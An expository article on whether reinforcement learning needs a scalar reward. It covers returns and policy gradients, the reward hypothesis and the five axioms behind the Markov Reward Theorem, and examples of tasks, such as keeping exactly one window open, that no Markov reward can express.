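# Whether reinforcement learning can do without a scalar reward

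## Why reinforcement learning uses a number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and getting feedback on how well they worked. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, race simulated cars and control robots, and they now use it on language models as well. In the standard setup, the feedback is a single number, the reward, and the only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

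Most goals that people care about do not come with a number, and researchers have proposed many ways to train agents without one. It helps to know the number's several uses when judging these proposals, because a method can drop it for one use and still rely on it for another.

### The loop and the return

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body. So does any circuit that computes the reward, because an agent that could set its own reward would have nothing left to learn.

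*Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ivanov, 2019) describes the interaction as a loop. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the loop repeats. At first the agent knows little more than which actions are available and what form the observations take, so its first choice is more or less random. The standard theory also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). The record of one run is called a trajectory. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

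A good action now may pay off only later, so the agent needs a way to compare rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is to add them up, giving less weight to the later ones:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The total $G$ is the return, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and ends the run. The right button gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 over three steps. With a discount of 0.9, the left button has a return of 0.5 and the right button has a return of $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$, so the agent should press the right button. With a discount of 0.7, the right button's return drops to 0.49, so the agent should press the left button.

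Ivanov interprets the discount $\gamma$ as the probability that the agent survives each step. Otherwise, it "dies" and collects nothing more. With a discount of 0.9, a reward two steps away is weighted by 0.81, the probability that the agent survives to collect it. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. At the same discount, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

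The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Value and reward can differ a great deal. Just after pressing the right button the agent is in a state whose next reward is zero and whose value is 0.9, because the payment of 1 is one step further off. Values at neighbouring states fit together by a simple rule,

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right],$$

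where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. In the example, $0.9 = 0 + 0.9 \times 1$, and one step earlier $0.81 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9$. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are ways of estimating these values from experience, since the environment hands over rewards directly but the agent has to learn the values.

### Four jobs for one number

In the two-button example, the number mainly serves to rank outcomes. 0.81 is more than 0.5, and for any two totals, either one is larger or they are equal. A list of numbers does not provide such a ranking by itself. If the environment gave separate values for speed and safety, the agent could not tell whether a faster policy was better than a safer one until somebody decided how much safety to give up for a given gain in speed.

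An agent can also add up numerical rewards over time, which a ranking alone doesn't allow. A ranking that puts 1 above 0.5 and 0.5 above nothing doesn't determine whether two rewards of 0.5 are better than a single reward of 1.

A numerical reward also lets the agent average over chance. Suppose the right button is faulty and gives its reward of 1 only with probability $p$. Its expected return is then $0.81p$, which beats the left button's certain 0.5 only if $p$ is above about 0.62. A ranking of the rewards could not settle that choice, because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between them as well as their order. If the left button's reward rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the three possible rewards (0, the left button's reward and 1) would stay in the same order, but the agent should then press left even if the right button never failed.

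Some changes to the rewards, however, don't affect the agent's choices. Doubling every reward has no effect on them, and neither does adding 1 to every reward in an endless task with a discount of 0.9, which raises the value of every state by 10. In a task that ends, the same addition can change which behavior is best. Designers often train an agent to leave a maze by giving it −1 for every step it spends inside, so that the quickest way out has the highest total. Adding 1 to each of those rewards makes every route total zero, and adding 2 makes staying in the maze the best choice.

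The remaining job is to weight the change that training makes to the policy. Consider a single decision, in which the agent sees a situation $x$ and produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, for instance the weights of a neural network. The average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

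To improve the policy, the training program needs the gradient of $J$, meaning the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises it fastest. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, that gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

The last expression is an average over the agent's own responses, so the program can estimate it by trying one. This gives the simplest policy-gradient update, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm:

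$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change to the parameters that would make the response just tried more likely. The reward $r$ scales that change, along with a small step size $\alpha$ to keep training stable. A reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and a negative reward makes the response less likely. In a task with many steps, the return that follows each action replaces $r$.

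The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the reward can be an arbitrary scalar function whose gradient is unknown, as *NFT* (2025) notes in a comparison of training methods for mathematical reasoning. It may come from the result of a game, a person's verdict or the output of a program that checks answers, as long as it ends up as a number that can multiply a gradient. A paragraph of criticism must first be turned into a number by a person or a program.

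Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, and researchers call the difference the advantage. If the agent presses both buttons equally often, its average return is 0.655. With that average as the baseline, the right button's advantage is +0.155 and the left's is −0.155, so the update makes the right button more likely and the left less likely. Without a baseline, the update would make whichever button the agent pressed more likely.

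Some methods skip the update. Evolutionary methods, for example, run many fixed policies, keep those that collected the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. They don't estimate values or need a gradient, but they still need each policy's total reward to decide which to keep.

### Labels, grades and unlabelled data

The other two main branches of machine learning define what is good quite differently. For example, a program might classify photographs as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Given a photograph of a cat, it might currently assign those labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

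In supervised learning, a program learning to name the animal in a photograph is given the correct label, such as "cat", whatever it would have guessed. In reinforcement learning, it makes a guess and receives a grade for that guess alone. A low grade for "dog" indicates that "dog" was a poor answer, but not which of the other answers was right. In unsupervised learning, the program has only photographs, without labels or grades. It can group photographs that look alike, but the groups may reflect the colour of the background rather than the animal.

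Suppose the program keeps one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient for the label "cat" is then +0.8 on the cat score, −0.5 on dog and −0.3 on fox. If the program instead guesses "dog" and receives a reward of −1, the update is +0.2 on cat, −0.5 on dog and +0.3 on fox. This makes the wrong guess less likely, as it should, but it raises the fox score more than the cat score.

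With a reward of 1 on the labelled answer, the two updates coincide exactly. Supervised learning adjusts the policy along

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

where $y^*$ is the label. Put $r = 1$ and $y = y^*$ into the policy-gradient update and the same expression comes out. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the two gradients side by side for language models, where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means training a model to reproduce answers written by experts. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) classes supervised fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning in which a teacher produces the responses and the advantage stays at 1 throughout, so that every word of the teacher's answer earns the same full credit.

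*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a language model with rewards of 0 or 1 as looking like supervised learning, except that the model being trained has generated the outputs. The photograph program guesses "cat" only one time in five, so with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, its average update is a fifth of the supervised one: +0.16, −0.10 and −0.06. The direction is the same, but the size would match only if a correct guess earned a reward of 5, which is one divided by its probability. If the program gave "cat" a probability of one in a million, a label would still correct it at once, but without a label it would in practice never guess "cat" and earn the reward.

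An agent that acts over many steps faces a further difficulty, because its actions affect what it sees next. Its examples are therefore not independent draws from one fixed source, which is the kind of data supervised learning works best with. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Unlike a learner that already has the right answers, the agent must also explore, that is, try actions that look worse than its current choice in case they are better.

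*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) traces the connection between supervised and reinforcement learning back to work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1997. It places fixed datasets and suitable reinforcement learning targets under one likelihood objective, with the same loss and training program for both. It also lists a family of self-training methods, among them STaR, ReST-EM and RAFT, in which a language model generates responses, a reward guides which ones are kept, and the model trains on those as if they were labels. These methods still depend on a reward to select the training data, even though the training formula doesn't contain one.

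Other kinds of machine learning also optimise a single number. Supervised learning maximises the average log-probability of the labels. A program that sorts photographs into groups typically minimises their total distance from the centres of the groups. Gradient training needs one quantity to raise or lower because, with two, a step that improves one may worsen the other.

In the other branches, however, an engineer writes the formula for that quantity and can calculate its value for any answer the program might give. In reinforcement learning, as Ivanov notes, the objective comes with the data. The agent receives a grade for the action it took but has no formula for how the grade depends on the action. Ivanov counts the requirement that the environment contain such a grade among the approach's weakest points, because for many real-life goals it is far from obvious what the number should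 be.

### The reward hypothesis

The case for using a number rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes are "well thought of" as attempts to maximise "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated the hypothesis on a web page in 2004. He has credited the suggestion to Michael Littman, who later presented it in his own lectures. Abel, Precup and colleagues call it Sutton and Littman's hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021).

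The wording makes this a strong claim. "Scalar" rules out lists, rankings and text. "Cumulative sum" and "expected value" refer to the adding and averaging described above, so goals that concern the worst run, or some pattern across a whole run, are natural candidates for counterexamples. "Received" means that the number comes from outside the agent. "All" means that one goal that no reward can express would refute the claim. "Well thought of" is much vaguer, and theorists have had to replace it with something exact before they could prove anything, usually by asking whether some reward ranks behaviours in the same order as the goal does.

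In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the reward hypothesis began as a way to organise thinking about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis before it, and that the field has come to presuppose it. They do not want to discard it, but they point out that it holds only for preferences that obey certain axioms, and they ask researchers to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

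The hypothesis also doesn't specify who should write the reward. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) argues that this question has been neglected and answers that people wrote the reward in every environment he knows of. Even the simplest cases took some work. The Go program AlphaGo received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move, but Go rule sets differ on a few rare final positions, so its designers had to adopt one under which a computer can score any game.

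OpenAI's team rewarded its agent for the video game Dota 2 with a weighted sum of many signals from the game. Experts on the game set the weights at the start and adjusted them a handful of times. When the team based the reward only on winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and partly stalled in the middle. Sony's designers rewarded their Gran Turismo racing agent for progress along the track, then had to add a reward for overtaking because the agent had learned to sit behind a fast opponent.

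Critics of scalar reward make three separate complaints:

- It is hard to write down, since for most tasks outside games nobody has a formula that gives high numbers to good behaviour and only to good behaviour.
- It carries little information, since one number at the end of a long attempt does not reveal which part of the attempt went wrong.
- It cannot express some goals at all, as *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues for tasks that have several objectives, tasks that call for aversion to risk, and "modal" tasks.

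### Three things one might remove

A researcher who proposes to do without reward may have any of three things in mind.

One such number is the supplied reward, which the environment or a designer gives to the agent. The complaint that rewards are hard to write down is about this number, and a method can avoid this difficulty by getting its goal from another source, such as expert demonstrations. Whether a reward counts as supplied depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Mathewson describes a line of research in which the agent computes the reward internally, using a function fixed by evolution. The reward no longer comes from the environment as those researchers define it, but it is still a number, and the agent still cannot change how it is computed during its lifetime.

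"Scalar reward" can also mean a training score, which is any number that ranks or weights behaviour during training, whatever its source. The complaint that a scalar reward carries too little information is about this kind of number. Self-training on selected responses uses a training score to decide which responses to keep. Ordinary supervised learning also has one, the log-probability of the label, which measures how well the program is doing on each example.

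The equivalent reward is a reward function that ranks behaviours exactly as the goal does, whether or not anyone ever computes it. People who complain that some goals lie beyond reward are claiming that no such function exists for those goals. One clearly exists for the photograph program. If the goal is to be right as often as possible, a reward of 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the others ranks every policy correctly. This equivalent reward would exist even if a team trained the program on labels and never supplied a reward.

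A goal can have a usable training score but no equivalent reward. Suppose a designer judges each policy by the worst outcome it can produce. That gives one grade per policy, and an evolutionary method could train on it. But no assignment of returns to outcomes makes the expected return rank policies in the same order. Suppose there are three outcomes, bad, middling and good, with returns rescaled to 0, $c$ and 1. The designer prefers a certain middling outcome to any gamble between good and bad that carries a chance of bad, even one that comes out good 999 times in 1,000. The expected return of such a gamble is its probability of coming out good, so $c$ must be larger than every probability below 1, which means it is at least 1. But the designer also prefers a certain good outcome to a certain middling one, which requires $c$ to be less than 1.

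## When a goal can be written as a reward

A designer who judges every policy by its worst possible outcome has a clear goal, but no reward function matches it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals do have a matching reward. They listed five conditions, or axioms, that a goal must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold, and did not try to confirm or refute the hypothesis itself. Four of the axioms come from the economics of the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

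They had two predecessors. Pitis (2019) asked in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* whether a rational agent must discount at a single fixed rate, and derived a more flexible discount from seven axioms. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) needed only one axiom beyond the classical four.

### Goals as preferences over histories

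Bowling and colleagues call an observation and the action that follows it a transition, $t$, and a finite sequence of transitions a history, $h$. The empty history is $\varepsilon$. Because chance affects what happens, an agent can rarely pick a history outright, so it picks between distributions over histories, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. They define a goal as a preference relation over those distributions. $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that they are equally good.

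A goal of this kind is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the distributions the agent's policies can produce. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every n from some point onward, its distribution over histories of length n is at least as good as the other's. This rule covers both tasks that never end and tasks with a deadline.

Bowling and colleagues make "well thought of" exact by requiring a reward function and a discount that rank every pair of policies as the goal does. A weaker reading would make the hypothesis trivial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if the goal were simply to follow one policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with it and −1 for any other would be enough. But a learning agent may never find the best policy, so it matters that the reward also ranks the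 second-best above the third-best.

### Four axioms and a utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated their four axioms for gambles in general. Suppose a robot fetches drinks for its owner, and each possible history ends with coffee, tea or water.

Completeness requires that, for any two distributions $A$ and $B$, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. The owner may prefer coffee to tea, prefer tea to coffee, or like them equally, but must be able to compare them.

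Transitivity requires that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. An owner who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water must prefer coffee to water. If they preferred water to coffee, no three numbers could represent their preferences, because coffee's number would have to be larger than tea's, tea's larger than water's, and water's larger than coffee's.

Independence concerns gambles that have a part in common. For any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

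$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

Suppose the drinks machine has a 30% chance of giving water whatever the robot orders. An owner who prefers coffee to tea should still want the robot to order coffee. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify this by imagining that whether the machine will give water is already fixed but unknown. If it will give water, the order makes no difference, and otherwise coffee is the better order.

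Continuity requires a break-even point. If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some probability $p$ makes $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. For an owner who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, some gamble between coffee and water must be exactly as good as a guaranteed cup of tea. A designer who judges gambles by their worst possible outcome has no such point, because any chance of the bad outcome makes a gamble worse than a guaranteed middling outcome.

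Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, called a utility, for which

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i).$$

The second equation makes the utility of a gamble the average of the utilities of its outcomes. We can choose only the zero point and the unit of $u$.

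The standard proof constructs utilities from the owner's choices between gambles, so the owner never has to name a score. Suppose coffee has a utility of 1 and water has a utility of 0. If the owner is indifferent between a certain tea and a gamble with an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of water, tea has a utility of 0.8.

These four axioms already give a scalar reward. Choose the zero point so that $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, and let the reward for a transition be the change in utility that it brings:

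$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. When these rewards are added up along a history, everything cancels except the utility of the whole history. Any goal that satisfies the four axioms is therefore a matter of maximising an expected sum of scalar rewards.

The difficulty is that $r(t; h)$ depends on the history $h$. The same cup of coffee may earn a different reward after every possible history, and the number of histories grows very quickly. With only two possible transitions at each step, there are more than a million histories of 20 steps. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. They therefore asked when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, is enough.

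### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward exists only if the owner's preferences about the future fit together in a certain way whatever has just happened. To say how, one has to compare the sizes of preferences while using nothing but preferences. Suppose that $A$ is better than $B$ by as much as $C$ is better than $D$. In utilities, $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$, which rearranges to $u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)$. Halving both sides turns this into a statement about two coin tosses:

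$$\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}D \sim \tfrac{1}{2}B + \tfrac{1}{2}C.$$

With unequal weights in place of the halves, the same method can express that one gap is 0.9 times another. Bowling and colleagues use it to state their new axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for the distribution $A$ with the transition $t$ put in front. For every transition $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, with the weight $w = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and for all $A$ and $B$,

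$$w\,(t \cdot A) + (1-w)\,B \;\sim\; w\,(t \cdot B) + (1-w)\,A.$$

Since $(1-w)/w = \gamma(t)$, in utilities this becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Putting $t$ in front of any two futures multiplies the gap between their values by $\gamma(t)$. If $t$ is a minute in a queue and $\gamma(t)$ is 0.9, the gap of 0.2 between coffee and tea becomes 0.18 when the owner has to queue first.

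The recursion for the return follows in one step. Let $B$ be the empty history, whose utility is 0, let $A$ be any history $h$, and define $r(t) = u(t)$. Then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

For a history of three transitions this gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$, which is the ordinary discounted return if $\gamma$ is constant. Conversely, if the recursion holds, then $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)u(h)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $h$, which rearranges to the axiom. Bowling and colleagues call the result the Markov Reward Theorem. There is a Markov reward and discount that ranks distributions in the same order as the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold, so expressing a goal as a Markov reward means accepting all five.

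The discount may vary from one transition to another, so the theorem covers several standard forms of reinforcement learning. A discount of 1 throughout gives a plain sum of rewards, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. Pitis supports letting the discount vary with an example in which someone walks forever along three parallel paths on a cliff and can drop to a lower path but not climb back. He assigns a utility to each route. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit some of the routes give the wrong values for others. Two paths that should be worth 100 and 0 come out at −30 and −20, in the wrong order, and every other fixed discount below 1 fails as well. A reward with a fixed discount can still make his best policy optimal, but it may rank worse policies in the wrong order.

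*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) states a narrower version of the fifth axiom for the common case of one fixed discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh earlier used a simpler condition called memorylessness, which requires that $A \succsim B$ exactly when $t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B$. This condition gives the same recursion but allows the multiplier to exceed 1. To get a plain sum, they needed a stronger axiom, additivity, which in effect fixes the multiplier at 1.

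### An agent that wants exactly one coffee

Suppose an agent wants one coffee, and prefers one to none and one to two. Let $c$ be the transition in which it stands in front of the machine and drinks a coffee, and suppose the machine looks the same every time. The recursion gives

$$u(\text{one}) = r \qquad \text{and} \qquad u(\text{two}) = r + \gamma r.$$

One coffee is better than none, so $r$ must be positive. The goal also requires a second coffee to make things worse, but $r + \gamma r$ is at least $r$ for any discount $\gamma \ge 0$. No Markov reward therefore fits the goal.

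The goal is perfectly consistent with the first four axioms. A utility of 1 for one coffee and 0 for any other number satisfies them all, and the corresponding history-dependent reward is +1 for the first coffee, −1 for the second and 0 after that. It is the fifth axiom that fails. Put $c$ for both $t$ and $A$, and the empty history for $B$, and the axiom becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,(\text{two}) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,(\text{none}) \;\sim\; \text{one}.$$

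A gamble between two coffees and none would have to be as good as one coffee for certain. But the agent prefers one coffee to either two or none, so no gamble between them can be as good.

Now suppose a light on the machine comes on after the first coffee and stays on. Drinking with the light off and drinking with the light on are then different transitions and can have different rewards. If the reward is +1 with the light off and −1 with it on, and the discount is 1, then one coffee has a utility of 1, two have a utility of 0, and three have a utility of −1. If the agent considers three coffees no worse than two, the designer can set the discount to 0 after any coffee drunk with the light on, so that later ones don't count. The recursion also gives a utility of 2 to drinking twice with the light off, but the machine never produces that history.

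Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest handling such goals by adding information about the past to the state. If the observation contained the entire history, every goal that satisfies the first four axioms would have a Markov reward for the histories that can actually occur. Whether the fifth axiom holds therefore depends on both the goal and what the observation contains. In the coffee example, a single light is enough, but someone had to know to record the number of coffees.

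### Whose observations the reward uses

The light need not be visible to the agent. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two settings by whose observations determine the reward. With subjective goals, the preferences concern the agent's own observations, so the agent could compute the reward itself. With objective goals, the preferences concern the observations of a designer, who may see more than the agent does and sends it the reward.

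Suppose the agent is a robot whose camera shows only the coffee machine, while its owner can also see the empty cups on the desk. The first and second coffees look identical in the robot's observations, so no Markov reward computed from those observations can treat them differently. The owner can, by sending +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Bowling and colleagues allow policies to use the whole history, so a robot with a memory can learn from these rewards to stop after one cup.

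In the objective setting, the theorem settles whether an equivalent reward exists, but the owner still has to find its values. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure that builds them from preferences alone. It ranks every transition, both on its own and repeated once, and then searches for break-even points to turn the ranking into utilities. A transition on its own has utility $r(t)$, and repeating it gives $r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$, so the discount can be calculated whenever $r(t)$ is not zero. Bowling and colleagues consider the procedure efficient because its running time grows only a little faster than the number of transitions. But the number of transitions can be enormous. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible values, and the owner would have to compare gambles involving all of them.

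### Values that resist comparison

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues discuss the reward hypothesis as their third dogma and examine what the axioms rule out. They accept the mathematics of the theorem, which Abel also worked on, and are mainly worried about the completeness axiom.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values can't be ranked against each other without a further standard. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in this way. Two ordinary experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast, may also lack a common unit. Completeness still requires every pair to be ranked, even if only as equal.

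Being unable to compare two options is different from considering them equal. Someone who considers two careers exactly equal should choose the first if its pay rises slightly, while someone who can't compare them may still be undecided. Bowling and colleagues accept this distinction and mention that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. In that theory, a utility can agree with every strict preference a person has, but it also ranks pairs on which the person had no view. A designer can still write a reward for such a person, but the agent will then act on comparisons the person never made.

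David Abel presented *Three Dogmas* to a journal club in March 2026, and Hadi describes the discussion in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*. The psychologist Alison Gopnik connected Chang's objection to Isaiah Berlin's view that real values can conflict tragically. She illustrated this with Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, whose art and obligations to his family do not fit on one scale. Abel agreed that treating goals as preferences is not a consensus view, but he finds preferences general enough to be hard to reject as a starting point. The published essay is more open on this point and describes preferences as one of several languages for goals.

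### Risk and independence

Ordinary caution about money is consistent with the axioms. A person who takes a guaranteed £40 over a coin toss for £100 may get less than twice as much utility from £100 as from £40. Preferences conflict with the axioms when the value of an outcome depends on what else could have happened.

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953. In a standard version, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many take the 10% chance. The two options in each pair share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is £1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence requires that this shared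 chance make no difference to the choice, so a person who takes the certain million should also take the 11% chance.

Some objectives in reinforcement learning violate independence by design. Suppose an agent scores each policy by its average return minus twice the variance of the return. It prefers a certain return of 2 to a certain return of 0. A fair coin toss between them has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −1, and the agent prefers a certain 0 even though the toss never returns less than 0. No utility function can reproduce these preferences, because the toss's expected utility is the average of $u(0)$ and $u(2)$, which can't be below both.

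Bowling and colleagues discuss a related case, in which an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty on variance is heavy enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by recording the first reward in the state, which makes it possible to reward the best policy in their example. This doesn't help with the refused coin toss, where the agent has no history to record. At the journal club, Abel was asked about conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, and said that sensitivity to risk breaks independence.

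Many algorithms also conflict with independence because they add a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied, measured by the entropy of its policy. If two buttons each have a value of 0.5 and the agent presses them equally often, independence makes the value of facing them 0.5, but an entropy bonus of weight 1 raises it to about 1.19. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) proposes applying independence only to chance events in the environment and treating the bonus as the value of being able to choose. He shows that, with some further axioms, this leads to the usual formula for the bonus. One of those axioms, which Pitis calls a strong assumption, ties the probability of an action to the value the agent would lose without it.

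### Outcomes too bad to trade

Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no benefit can make up for any chance of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what happens if a designer holds this view about one unsafe outcome. It uses Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that the other three axioms still give a utility without continuity, but that the utility may be a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order, like words in a dictionary. For a single unsafe outcome, the list needs two entries, so the agent first compares the probability of staying safe and considers expected reward only to break a tie. A policy with a 99% chance of safety and an expected reward of 5 beats one with a 98% chance and an expected reward of 1,000.

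With memorylessness added, the recursion still holds, but $r$ becomes a list and a matrix replaces $\gamma$. Even this form doesn't fit the designer who looks only at the worst outcome, because independence fails as well. That designer prefers a guaranteed good outcome to a guaranteed middling one, but is indifferent once both options carry the same small chance of a bad outcome.

In practice, few people apply such a strict priority. An agent that did would give up any amount of reward to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. An agent with a scalar reward that includes a penalty of a million for disaster would accept that extra chance, but only in exchange for at least 0.001 units of expected reward. Whether this scalar reward approximates the designer's goal depends on whether the designer would ever make that trade.

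### People who break the axioms

Human choices violate the axioms in other ways too, and people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, takes the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. This contradicts the fifth axiom, under which adding the same 100 days before both options may weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it.

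Defenders of reward reply that such choices reflect the limits of people's thinking and don't establish what their goals are. Pitis regards violations as a necessary result of people's limited time, memory and attention (bounded rationality). Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and claim only that a reward can express goals a person can state rationally. At the journal club, Michael DeWeese argued that the brain values things as different as a walk on the beach and an apple in a common currency, roughly dopamine. Hadi reports DeWeese's view that apparent violations may come from the proxies and normalisations a bounded brain uses.

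This reply is convincing for slips that a person would correct on reflection, such as an error in arithmetic. It is less convincing for someone who understands Allais's two choices, sees that they conflict with independence and stands by both. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an observer could attribute any awkward choice to a shortcut. An engineer writing a reward for someone who stands by both choices still has to decide which one to treat as the mistake, because no utility function fits both.

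## Tasks that no reward function expresses

An engineer with one task in one environment usually wants to know whether some Markov reward can express that task, not whether the task satisfies five axioms. Abel and colleagues studied this narrower question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, two years before Bowling and colleagues published their theorem, and found very simple tasks that no Markov reward can express.

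### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" describes a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and may know the environment in far more detail than Bob does. She can convey the task only through a Markov reward, and Bob learns to maximise his discounted return. This setup separates the task itself from the reward Alice uses to communicate it.

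Alice's task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each one beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies. Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get halfway within twenty.

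The orderings matter because naming the best behaviour leaves the others unranked. In a standard textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three forms of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express. The same example, with two states and two actions, works for all three.

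### One window open

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between the front and back windows of a house, and leaves each one open or shut. Its owner wants exactly one window open, because two make a draught and none leaves the air stale. The state records only which window the robot is at. Let the rewards for opening and shutting the front window be $a$ and $b$, and those for the back window $c$ and $d$. Starting at the front, one round brings:

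| Front | Back | Acceptable? | Return from one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | shut | yes | $a + \gamma d$ |
| shut | open | yes | $b + \gamma c$ |
| open | open | no | $a + \gamma c$ |
| shut | shut | no | $b + \gamma d$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of the four rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

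The same conclusion follows from thinking about single actions. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then opening and shutting are both optimal actions at each window. Any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy, so all four policies are optimal. Under a Markov reward, whether opening the back window is good can't depend on what the robot did at the front. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount or how actions move the agent between states doesn't help.

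No reward function can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every cell, so a zigzag that mixes them is optimal too.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an exact rule for such cases. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it consists of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. For any such set, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. In the window example, nine of the 15 possible sets of acceptable deterministic policies meet this condition. Under Abel's looser version, 13 pass, and only "exactly one window open" and its opposite, "both windows alike", fail.

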